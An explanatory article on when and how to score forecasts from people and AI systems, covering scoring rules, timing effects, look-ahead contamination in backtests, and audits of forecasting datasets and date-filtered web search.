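# When to Score AI Predictions, Plans and Warnings: Separating Foresight from Leaked Outcomes

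## What it means to score a prediction too late

An evaluator scores a forecast by comparing it with the outcome. The score measures foresight only if the forecaster had no access to any part of the outcome when making the forecast. Researchers now score AI systems this way as well as people. They ask language models (programs trained on very large bodies of text) how likely an election result or a merger is. They also ask whether an AI system's plan of work will succeed, and they build monitors that warn when another system is about to go wrong. In all of these cases, predictions made later tend to score better, often because part of the answer is already available.

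### One forecast of one election

The contest for the US Senate on 3 November 2026 is a convenient example because people bet on it for months. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 65 cents implies a probability of about 65%. A Democratic Senate traded at that price on one such market, Polymarket, on 2 October (Mark, 2026, *Polymarket now has the Democrats sweeping the US Senate midterms*). The probability was 72% two days before the vote (Croucher, 2026, *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*). On election day it was 74% a few hours before the first polls closed and 98% at 8:40 p.m. Eastern time (Austin, 2026, *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say*). The Democrats won, and by the next day Reuters had published an assessment of the markets' predictions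 (2026, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*).

| Time of reading | Probability of a Democratic Senate | Squared gap from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 65% | 0.1225 |
| 1 November | 72% | 0.0784 |
| 3 November, before the first polls closed | 74% | 0.0676 |
| 3 November, 8:40 p.m. | 98% | 0.0004 |

Any of the first three rows is a defensible measure of how well these traders forecast the election. The fourth also reflects early election returns. The price rose 9 points in the month before election day, then 24 points on the day itself as traders reacted to the first returns.

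Prices on Kalshi, a rival exchange, could be read even later. Under Kalshi's published rules for contracts on control of Congress, trading ends at 10 a.m. on 1 February of the year in which the new Congress begins. The contract then pays according to the party of the chamber's leader on that date (for the Senate, the president pro tempore). The CFTC, the US regulator of such exchanges, describes the settlement in the same way. Under those rules, a contract on the 2026 vote could trade for ninety days after the vote. The winning party's contract would presumably trade just under a dollar, since a senator can still die or change party before February. At 99 cents the squared gap is 0.0001, but the price would reflect traders' knowledge of the election result rather than their ability to predict it.

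Four terms distinguish these readings. The *event time* is when the outcome becomes fixed, here when the last polls close on the night of 3 November. The *resolution time* is when a platform or an evaluator formally records the outcome, which under Kalshi's terms could be the following February. The *information cutoff* is the time after which nothing learned may influence the forecast under test. The evaluator has to choose it, and for an election it should fall some hours before the event time, because the eastern states publish counts while people further west are still voting. *Lead time* is the time from the forecast to the event. It was 32 days for the price of 2 October and a few hours for the price at 8:40 p.m., and it would be negative for a price from January.

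*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), puts the same idea into symbols. The forecast is P(Z = 1 | I_t), the probability that the event Z happens given I_t, the information available strictly before the decision time t. A forecast is admissible only if it depends on I_t alone. The survey also requires t to come before the resolution date, τ. A January price for the Senate contract satisfies t < τ, but the survey's definition of its subject excludes that price by also requiring that nobody has yet observed the outcome at time t.

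### Foresight and detection

Foresight means anticipating an outcome that is not yet visible, while detection means recognising one that has already happened or is already in view. Their scores can differ widely, as they did in the Brazilian presidential runoff of 25 October 2026. That morning, Polymarket gave Flávio Bolsonaro an 81% chance of winning, but he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 48.2% to 51.8% (Landymore, 2026, *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*). At 7:20 p.m., with the official count at 50.4% to 49.6%, Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Lula a 91% chance (Mendoza, 2026, *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*). The squared error is 0.81², or about 0.66, for the morning price and 0.09², or about 0.008, for the evening price. The evening error is about eighty times smaller because bettors could see the official count by then, not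 because they had become better at forecasting.

One miss does not prove that the morning price was unreasonable. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 81% should be wrong about one time in five. Landymore makes a similar allowance but adds that the polls had pointed to a tight race. The evening price can't show whether the morning price was reasonable. It shows that traders could interpret a partial count, which takes some skill when the candidates are less than a point apart, but that is a different skill from the forecasting that missed in the morning.

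Detection is useful and often sufficient, as with a smoke alarm. A monitor that recognises a break-in under way gives an operator the chance to cut the connection, even if it could not have predicted the break-in the day before. The problem arises when someone uses a score earned by detection to make a decision that requires foresight, such as whether to let an AI system begin a task that nobody can undo.

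### What the answer looks like while it forms

When a prediction is about the world, evidence of the answer becomes public gradually. An election produces exit polls, then partial counts, then a concession speech, and a regulator may issue a press release before a merger closes. This evidence is dated, at least in principle, so an evaluator can set a cutoff date and try to keep later information from the forecaster.

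A judgement of an agent's plan is harder to place in time. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or search the web in a series of steps. Suppose an agent proposes to repair a faulty program by rewriting one module, and a judge (a person or another model) must predict whether the repair will work. Before the first step, the judge has only the plan. By the thirtieth step, the agent has run the program's tests, two have failed, and the error messages are in the record. So the outcome gradually appears in the tool results during the run. The part of the run that exists at a given step is its *prefix*, and the information cutoff is a step number instead of a date. A judge who reads a long prefix and predicts that the repair will fail may be right every time without being able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

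The interval between a monitor's warning and the event it predicts can be as short as a few words. A language model writes text in small pieces, and before each piece it computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, which determine how likely each possible next piece is. Some monitors use the text written so far, and others use the internal states. Just before the model writes a wrong answer, its internal states may already contain that answer, in which case the monitor is detecting words the model is about to write. Written reasoning can pose the same problem, because a model may state its conclusion several paragraphs before the line marked as the answer. In such cases, the event time could be when the final answer appears or an earlier moment, not directly observed, when the computation had in effect settled it. Whether a monitor gives warning "in advance" therefore depends on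 which moment its developers count from.

### How outcomes leak in

The cleanest test puts questions to a forecaster while they are still open and then waits. Since the wait can last months or years, researchers often turn to a *backtest*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain the attraction: a backtest gives an immediate result, and developers can compare each new model with the last. The price is that the outcomes already exist somewhere, and they can find their way back. Information from after the information cutoff that reaches the system or its judge is *look-ahead contamination*. It has five main routes:

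- The model's training data may contain reports of the outcome, either because the event came before the training cutoff (the date at which, by the developer's account, the data end) or because the data in fact run on past that date.
- A search limited to old pages may return a page that its owner has since updated.
- The choice of questions can give answers away: a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, to take an example from Paleka and colleagues, could enter a backtest in 2025 as a settled question only if the answer was no, because her hundredth birthday would have come in 2026.
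- A system's own unfolding work adds evidence at each step, so a forecast from late in a run rests partly on results.
- A judge who knows how things ended may rate the original decision by its ending, a tendency that psychologists call hindsight bias.

The first three routes belong mainly to backtests, and an evaluator can close them by asking only about events that have not happened yet, though this means waiting for the outcomes. The other two remain open in a live test, because the agent still produces tool results as it works, and a reviewer who reads the record later may already have heard how the job turned out. A live test also does not prevent an evaluator from reading the forecast too late, as the Senate prices show. The evaluator needs a rule fixed beforehand to prevent that, such as reading every forecast at the same preset moment (fixed-horizon scoring).

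### Three ways to put a number on it

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average it over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the average of the squares is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

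A Brier score means little without some knowledge of the questions. If events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time can expect a score of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, with no insight into any single case. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with fifty such questions and fifty coin-flips. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin-flips, which gives 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives a better overall score of about 0.1. The mix of questions can therefore determine which forecaster scores better. Two Brier scores from different sets of questions, or from the same set at different lead times, are not directly comparable.

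*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster says 70% on ten occasions and the event follows on seven of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won when the forecast implied one in ten, but the forecast is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, rates the informed forecaster slightly better, at about 0.0085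 compared with 0.0099.

Studies of monitors more often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor has scored five agent runs. The two that failed got 0.9 and 0.4, and the three that succeeded got 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, the failure has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would change the Brier score but not the AUROC.

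Suppose the evaluator instead records the same monitor's scores a few steps later in each run. By then, an error message has appeared in the run that scored 0.4, and the monitor raises that run's score to 0.95. If the other four scores stay the same, both failures now rank above all three successes and the AUROC is 1. The monitor has not changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the error message.

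## Why the same skill earns a better score later

The monitor in the last example scored better a few steps later, even though it hadn't changed. The same happens to a forecaster who makes no mistakes, and for the Brier score we can calculate the size of the effect with a little algebra.

### The best score available at a given moment

Let Y be the outcome, counted as 1 or 0 as before, and let H_t be everything the forecaster has learned by step t. A step may be a day in the life of an election question or one action by an agent. The true probability at that step is

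q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t).

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) interpret an agent's probability of success, q, as the share of runs that succeed when the agent is restarted many times from the same prefix. The probability the forecaster reports, f, may be quite different from q.

If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports f, the squared gap is (1 − f)² with probability q and f² otherwise. The expected Brier score is therefore

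q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The last term is zero only when f equals q, so only an honest report gets the best expected score. This makes the Brier score *strictly* proper. Under a rule that is merely proper, some dishonest reports may tie with the honest one. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute gap between forecast and outcome as an example of a score that is not strictly proper. When the true probability is 60%, an honest forecaster has an expected gap of 0.48, while one who claims the event is certain has a better expected gap of 0.40.

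The other term, q(1 − q), remains even for a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 when the event is a toss-up and zero when the outcome is certain. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score at step t is the mean of q_t(1 − q_t) over everything that might have happened by then, and nobody with the same information can expect to beat it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average score is 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly. They can improve their average by picking easy questions, and picking a late moment has the same effect because the questions are easier by then.

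### Why waiting helps on average

A forecaster who expects to be at 80% next week, on average, should be at 80% today. In symbols, q_t equals the expected value of q_{t+1} given H_t, which mathematicians call the martingale property. It follows that

E[q_{t+1}(1 − q_{t+1}) | H_t] = q_t(1 − q_t) − Var(q_{t+1} | H_t).

As information arrives, the perfect forecaster's expected score falls by the average squared change in the probability. This amount is a variance, so it cannot be negative and the expected score cannot rise. If there is no news, the score stays the same. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove more generally, in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, that adding information never worsens an ideal forecast's expected score. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives a version for two people who start from the same prior beliefs, in which the better-informed one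 has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule.

These results hold only on average. A single question can become harder, as when a merger has a 95% chance of closing until a regulator objects and the chance falls to 50%. The perfect forecaster's expected score on that question worsens from 0.0475 to 0.25. The argument also assumes that the forecaster keeps all its earlier information. A monitor that reads only the last few steps of an agent's run may have less information at step 30 than it had at step 10, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

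The same equation can be used to test forecasters without knowing outcomes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that a rational forecaster's squared movements must equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty, so forecasts that move more than this are inconsistent. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and also checks whether an agent's next change of belief was predictable from information it already had. Such tests can detect a forecaster who overreacts but not one who knows nothing, since a person who says 50% throughout would pass.

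### Three coin flips

Suppose the question is whether the majority of three fair coin flips will be heads.

| Flips seen | True probability of a heads majority | Perfect forecaster's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 |
| One | 75% or 25% | 0.1875 |
| Two | 100%, 50% or 0% | 0.125 |
| Three | 100% or 0% | 0 |

After two flips, the coins match half the time, which settles the majority, so the perfect forecaster's error is zero. When they differ, the third flip decides the majority, and the expected error is 0.25. The average error after two flips is therefore 0.125.

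Suppose a flawed forecaster does not quite see that two matching flips settle the question, and gives the leading side only 80% after two alike and 50% after a split. The expected score is half of 0.04 plus half of 0.25, or 0.145. That is worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.125 at the same moment, but better than the 0.1875 a perfect forecaster would get one flip earlier. The flaw raises the expected score by 0.02, while the extra flip lowers it by 0.0625, about three times as much. Because these are expected scores, asking more questions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

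*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting whether robots will complete their tasks, defines a Brier score for each step and splits it into two parts. The first is the squared calibration error. The second is p(1 − p), where p is how often the event follows forecasts of a given value, and it measures the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. The flawed forecaster has 0.02 and 0.125 after two flips, and the perfect one has 0 and 0.1875 after one. In this example the split separates the flaw from the timing, but it won't always. Someone who ignores both flips and says 50% has a calibration error of 0 and a remainder of 0.25, and these numbers don't show whether the information was missing or the forecaster ignored it. To find out, an evaluator has to compare forecasters at the same step.

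### Four ways to score a changing forecast

Most forecasters revise as they go, so the evaluator has a series of forecasts for each question and has to turn it into one score. Suppose there is one flip a day, and a forecaster reports before the first flip, after one and after two. The perfect forecaster's expected score then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Weights on the three forecasts | Expected score |
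|---|---|---|
| Last forecast | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |
| Daily average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.1875 |
| Fixed horizon, after one flip | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1875 |
| Weights set in advance, heavier early | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.208 |
| Weights set in advance, heavier late | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.167 |

Raghu and colleagues prove that scoring just the last forecast gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only in that forecast, so the earlier ones can be anything. Some evaluators of agents instead score the average of the forecasts, which is worse because a dishonest forecaster can then beat an honest one. In their example, the true probability is 50% at the first step and moves to either 70% or 30% at the second. The honest forecaster's average is 60% or 40%, ten points off the best final estimate. A forecaster who says 50% and then exaggerates to 90% or 10% averages exactly 70% or 30% and scores better.

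The daily average scores each day's forecast separately and then averages the scores, so the result depends on which days count. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that most research on forecasting tournaments starts the average on the day of a person's first forecast. The flawed coin forecaster could then join after two flips, score 0.145 and beat a perfect forecaster who had been there from the start. One fix gives latecomers the group's average score for the days they missed, though they still benefit from the group's progress while they wait. Another gives them the score of an uninformed guess for those days, 0.25 here. The flawed latecomer would then get (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.145)/3, or 0.215, which is worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.1875.

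Under fixed-horizon scoring, no one gains by waiting beyond the preset moment, but the evaluator discards all other forecasts and measures foresight at only one distance. Someone who forecasts well a month ahead may forecast poorly a year ahead, so an evaluator who cares about both needs two scores. Comparing forecasts made at the same moment also doesn't settle every comparison, because the choice of proper scoring rule determines which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains.

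Weights set in advance use the whole series of forecasts. Any positive weights preserve the incentive to forecast honestly, but the choice of weights determines what the score measures. Schuler and colleagues want the weights to rise towards the end. They argue that a late error, made when the question has become easy, is a worse sign than an early one. They acknowledge the objection that decisions often rest on early forecasts, but reply that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. That is a reasonable worry when each person answers a handful of questions, but over hundreds of questions the luck mostly averages out. Rising weights also base most of the score on forecasts made when the answer is most visible, while an evaluator who must decide early needs to know how good the early forecasts are.

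Their data suggest that how a score weighted each day mattered less than how it treated missing days. They scored 9,694 people on 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The scores that filled in missing days agreed closely with one another whatever weights they used, with regression coefficients of 0.94 to 1.00, but their coefficients with the ordinary Brier score were only 0.63 to 0.69. Probability training and teamwork improved the ordinary score but had no detectable association with the scores that took account of timing. The evidence for rising weights in particular is weaker. It is partly that they favour "superforecasters", the top 2%, but earlier research had selected those people by their ordinary Brier scores. In the simulations, the advantage of rising weights disappeared when a person's tendency to delay was unrelated to skill.

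### When questions close at different times

A forecaster's average daily score also depends on how long the question stays open. Suppose the coin platform takes three extra days to record the result, during which everyone can see all three coins. The perfect forecaster's daily average improves from 0.1875 to 0.094. Forecasters will therefore look better on a set of questions whose results are recorded slowly.

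Early closing does more harm, because it can make dishonesty pay. Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it does not happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. The forecaster gives a probability p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks are the whole average. If not, they are 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

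0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.74. The forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 74%, and the gain is large: about 0.026 against 0.081 for the honest report. Good Judgment Open and other platforms built on the same software used a score of this kind. The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during the original US government tournament, and that other participants had voted not to correct it.

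Dividing by the length the question was *scheduled* to run fixes this. Two weeks of a year-long question then count as 2/52 whether the event happens or not, and reporting honest probabilities is again the best strategy. Questions that close early count for less, which is correct but confusing. Metaculus, a forecasting site that already scored this way, had to add an explanation for users.

Even then, the timing of forecasters' rewards can distort what they report. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a best-of-three match that one player leads 1–0. If the players are evenly matched, this is the coin question after one flip, and the leader wins with probability 75%. The leader can win the match in the second game but can't lose it until the third. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula, a forecaster who values a reward after the second game 1.5 times as much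 as the same reward after the third does best to report 80%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for signs of impatience in Metaculus data, sorting questions by hand into 775 whose outcome had a scheduled date and 798 that could close early only if the event happened. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the scheduled questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference remained after adjusting for topic and for who had chosen to answer. People might simply overestimate unscheduled events, so this doesn't prove impatience. But a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen showed the opposite error, as expected if forecasters were impatient. Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies and prefer the simplest, asking whether the event will have happened by a given date and holding back all rewards until then.

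### Counting forward and counting back

"Thirty days ahead" can mean thirty days before the event or a preset number of days after the question opened. For an election the choice hardly matters, because everybody knows the date in advance. For a war, a resignation or a machine failure, nobody can tell which day is thirty days before the event until it happens, so picking that day uses the outcome.

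If a machine part has a 10% chance of failing in any week it is still working, a perfect forecaster says 10% at the start of every week. If the evaluator scores only the forecasts made one week before a failure, every forecast is followed by a failure and the perfect forecaster gets a poor score of 0.81. If the evaluator instead scores the forecasts for all parts still working at the start of week five, a tenth of those parts fail that week and the score is 0.09. Hoga and Lehmann call the general problem a "surprisingly early bias" because events with a short observed wait are, almost by definition, events that came sooner than expected. They therefore declined to estimate how the distortion in their data varied with the time to the event.

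Counting back from the end of a run can also reveal the outcome to the forecaster. Raghu and colleagues ran an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the runs that finished took 9.88 steps on average and those cut off by the step limit took 30. If an evaluator read every run at its halfway point, that would be around step 5 for a typical finished run and step 15 for one that the limit cut off. A monitor that knew only the step number could then tell the two groups apart fairly well. A language model can exploit the date on a test question in a similar way. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define their score by counting forward, step by step, but they report it at fractions of each run's length to compare long and short runs. This is a fair way to describe past runs, but no live monitor can use it, because nobody knows where halfway is until the run has ended.

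Counting steps forward from the start also has a drawback. By step 20 the short runs are over, so the score covers only the remaining runs, which are probably harder. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing a step that nearly all runs reach. Even when some runs have ended, the selection depends only on what was visible by that step.

### A proper score for a whole run

Raghu and colleagues built their Trajectory Proper Score for agents that state a probability of success at every step. If F_t is the forecast at step t of a run with T steps, the score is

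TPS = Σ w_t S(F_t, Y), summed from t = 1 to T.

S is any strictly proper score for which higher is better, such as the negative squared difference between forecast and outcome, or the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The evaluator chooses the weights w_t beforehand, and they are positive and add up to 1.

Their theorem states that the expected score is highest if and only if F_t = q_t at every step. The proof treats each step separately. Given the history so far, strict propriety makes q_t the single best report for that step, and no report changes the score of any other step. Departing from the honest report q_t therefore lowers the expected score at that step, and because the weights are positive, these losses add up and never cancel. This holds even though all the forecasts concern the same outcome and depend heavily on one another.

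By default, the weights decrease linearly, w_t = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a run of three steps. Early steps get more weight because a wrong probability early in a run can affect the actions that follow and the chances of recovery. Schuler and colleagues recommend the opposite weighting.

The theorem needs fixed weights, but in the experiments by Raghu and colleagues, the weights depend on T, the final length of each run. They note that the theorem then holds separately for each length. But a forecaster at step 1 doesn't know the length, which may depend on the outcome. Suppose half of all runs succeed in 10 steps and the other half fail after 30. The first forecast has weight 2/11 in the successes and 2/31 in the failures. If the score is the squared gap, a forecaster who believes the chance of success is 50% would do best to say 31/42, or about 74%. This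 is the early-closing problem again, and the same repair should work. Every run's weights would be based on the full step limit and stay fixed when a run ends early.

### Runs and questions without an outcome

Many runs stop before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded, usually because they reach a limit on steps or cost. Statisticians call such records *censored*. Leaving them out biases the sample towards easy tasks. For a run that stops at step Z, Raghu and colleagues replace the missing score at each earlier step with its expected value,

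q_Z S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(F_t, 0),

where q_Z is the probability of success given everything up to the stop. The evaluator can estimate it by letting copies of the run continue. Honest reporting remains the best policy for the steps that took place, under two assumptions:

- For a given task, the moment of stopping is independent of when the outcome would have become clear. A fixed step limit satisfies this, but a monitor that halts runs because they are going badly does not.
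- Once the record up to the stop is known, the fact of stopping carries no further information about the outcome.

Estimating q_Z is demanding, and the easier alternative is to set it to zero, which treats every unfinished run as a failure. The score then rewards a different forecast, the probability that the run will both finish *and* succeed. Of 500 WebShop runs, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 that broke off on the agent's own malformed output, because such errors are probably correlated with failure and so violate the assumptions. That left 163 finished runs and 145 cut off by the step limit. The forecasts scored −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 when the cut-off runs were added as failures. Forecasting 50% at every step scores −0.693, so the same forecasts are worse than that baseline under the first evaluation and better under the second. Raghu and colleagues rightly attribute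 the change to the evaluation and not to the agent.

Open questions in a forecasting tournament cause the same problem. Imagine a hundred questions that open on 1 January, each asking whether some event will happen by 31 December. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about ten events have happened, and those ten questions have closed with a yes. None has closed with a no, because that can't happen until the end of December. Scoring the closed questions in June, where lower is better, gives 0.64 to a forecaster who correctly says 20% for every question and 0.01 to one who always says 90%. The following January, with all hundred closed, their scores are 0.16 and 0.65. The bias runs the other way for questions that can close early only with a no, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012, a question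 from the tournament that Schuler and colleagues studied.

Waiting until most questions have closed is not enough. Hoga and Lehmann kept only questions whose outcome was certain to be known by the day they collected their data, whichever way it went. Under that rule, a question with a December deadline stays out of the scores until December, even if an event settles it in March.

Evaluators who can't wait for an outcome sometimes score forecasts against a stand-in. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by the developer of a forecasting bot, considers using the current crowd forecast or interim results, such as the number of flu cases so far. Its main objection to the crowd forecast is that a bot could look it up, repeat it, and seem to be an excellent forecaster. Raghu and colleagues show that honest reporting remains optimal exactly when the stand-in's average value, given what the forecaster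 knew at the earlier step, equals the true probability at that step. A crowd whose forecasts are systematically too high, as the Metaculus forecasters' were for unscheduled events, would fail that condition, and any system scored against it would do best by copying the error.

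## Audits of tests built from past events

In the example of the hundred year-long questions, every question that had closed by June had the answer yes. Scoring only those questions distorts the result even if nothing leaks. A forecaster who knows how the evaluator picked them can also work out the answers. Answers can enter a backtest through the questions themselves or through the documents the forecaster reads, and researchers have audited both.

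### Questions that give away their own answers

Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a conversation with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. Similarly, if the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday can be graded before that date, the answer must be no. The forecaster can work out both answers from the deadline in the question and roughly when the evaluator is grading, without knowing anything about astronomy or the queen's health.

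Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. One dataset, released by Danny Halawi and colleagues in 2024, consists of questions that closed between June 2023 and January 2024, including some that could have stayed open much longer. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Without a civil war, the question would still be open, so its presence in the dataset implies a yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had this flaw. In PROPHET, a dataset of questions that had closed by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

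Shares of this size could change the order of two systems with similar scores, but they can't make a poor forecaster look like a good one. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20, the affected questions are as hard as the rest, and the forecaster gets all of them exactly right. The score then improves by about 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that any published result depends on these flaws.

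They propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the scoring date. The Sudan question fails this test until 2036, even if a war begins earlier. Hoga and Lehmann used the same rule for their Metaculus data. The rule leaves fewer questions, and the supply is already short because a backtest should use only events from after the model's training cutoff, and developers now release models sooner after that date and replace them faster. Most remaining questions have short deadlines, and a system that forecasts well over a few weeks may not do so over a year.

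### Questions written after the event

Evaluators who run short of questions often have a language model turn recent news into questions that someone might have asked beforehand. Reporters cover the schools that closed in Nevada, not the schools that stayed open in Washington, so the questions tend to be about things that happened. They also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about. One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Hui Dai and colleagues, is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street during a few days in November 2024. A forecaster who takes the question at face value should give this a tiny probability, but one who knows that it came from a news story should say yes.

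Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle is too specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective. For a more objective test, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones. DeBERTa received no documents and predated the events, so it had to rely on the wording of the questions. Its accuracy was above 80% on the yes-or-no questions, which the team had balanced so that a constant answer would get 50%. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, it reached up to 80%. When the team rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice chance.

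Some of this success could reflect legitimate use of base rates, since a question's wording also shows what kind of event it concerns. However, the same method reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, two forecasting sites where people write questions before the event. The difference suggests that most of the success on Daily Oracle came from how the model had written the questions.

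One partial fix is to add a near-copy of each question with the opposite answer. This balances the yes and no answers but leaves the implausible detail in place, and it can't supply missing questions. For example, if a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model that generates questions from news will probably never produce one about the company's third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and its answer is zero.

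Sometimes the answer is in the text of the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a model write questions from about 248,000 news articles, with short answers such as a name or a place. A second model then picked the best question from each article. Although the first model had been told not to reveal the answers, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest. Chandak and colleagues also trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

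News-based questions can also have the wrong date. Newspapers report some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, long after they happen, so a question may be dated well after the event. A search that correctly stops the day before that date can then return the answer. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was available. This check and others cut 1,000 candidate questions to 302.

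The same problem affects questions that weren't written from news. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) let their forecasters read anything dated up to the day before a question's recorded resolution. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated on that last permitted day. The researchers kept the question in their results because removing questions after looking at the models' answers would introduce a different bias.

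### What a date filter lets through

A forecaster in a backtest usually needs documents, because its training data end before the events it has to predict. The common method is to search the live web, using the search engine's date filter to request only pages dated before the information cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, which the team ran on Google and DuckDuckGo with the cutoff set at the day the question opened. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

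OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 to 4 for information from after the cutoff:

- 0: nothing from after the cutoff, or nothing relevant, such as a copyright notice with a later year
- 1: later information on the topic that would not help a forecaster
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: a major signal, such as news that a parliament has taken up the treaty that the question asks about
- 4: the answer itself

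The next table shows how many questions had at least one page at or above each grade.

| Worst leak among a question's pages | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Grade 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Grade 3 or higher (major leak) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Grade 4 (direct answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The table includes a question if even one page in a hundred has a leak, so a system that reads only the first ten results would encounter fewer leaks. About a third of the pages contained something from after the cutoff, though often nothing useful. The share was above 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 and about 27% for those from 2025, which is consistent with pages picking up more later material as they age.

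The grades are reasonably reliable. Two people graded 134 of the pages, and the model agreed with them on 76% (treating 0 and 1 as the same grade). Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. However, the model could see the correct answer while grading, which probably helped it find leaks but may also have led it to count hints that a forecaster without the answer would miss.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got past the filters. The most obvious is that site owners update old pages. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The search returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017 but now covered launches through 2023.

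A page can also pick up later material around an unchanged article. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023, which settles the question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater on its forecasting system, describes a similar leak from a live data feed. A search for information on a company's shares, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, returned a result that included the price from July 2025.

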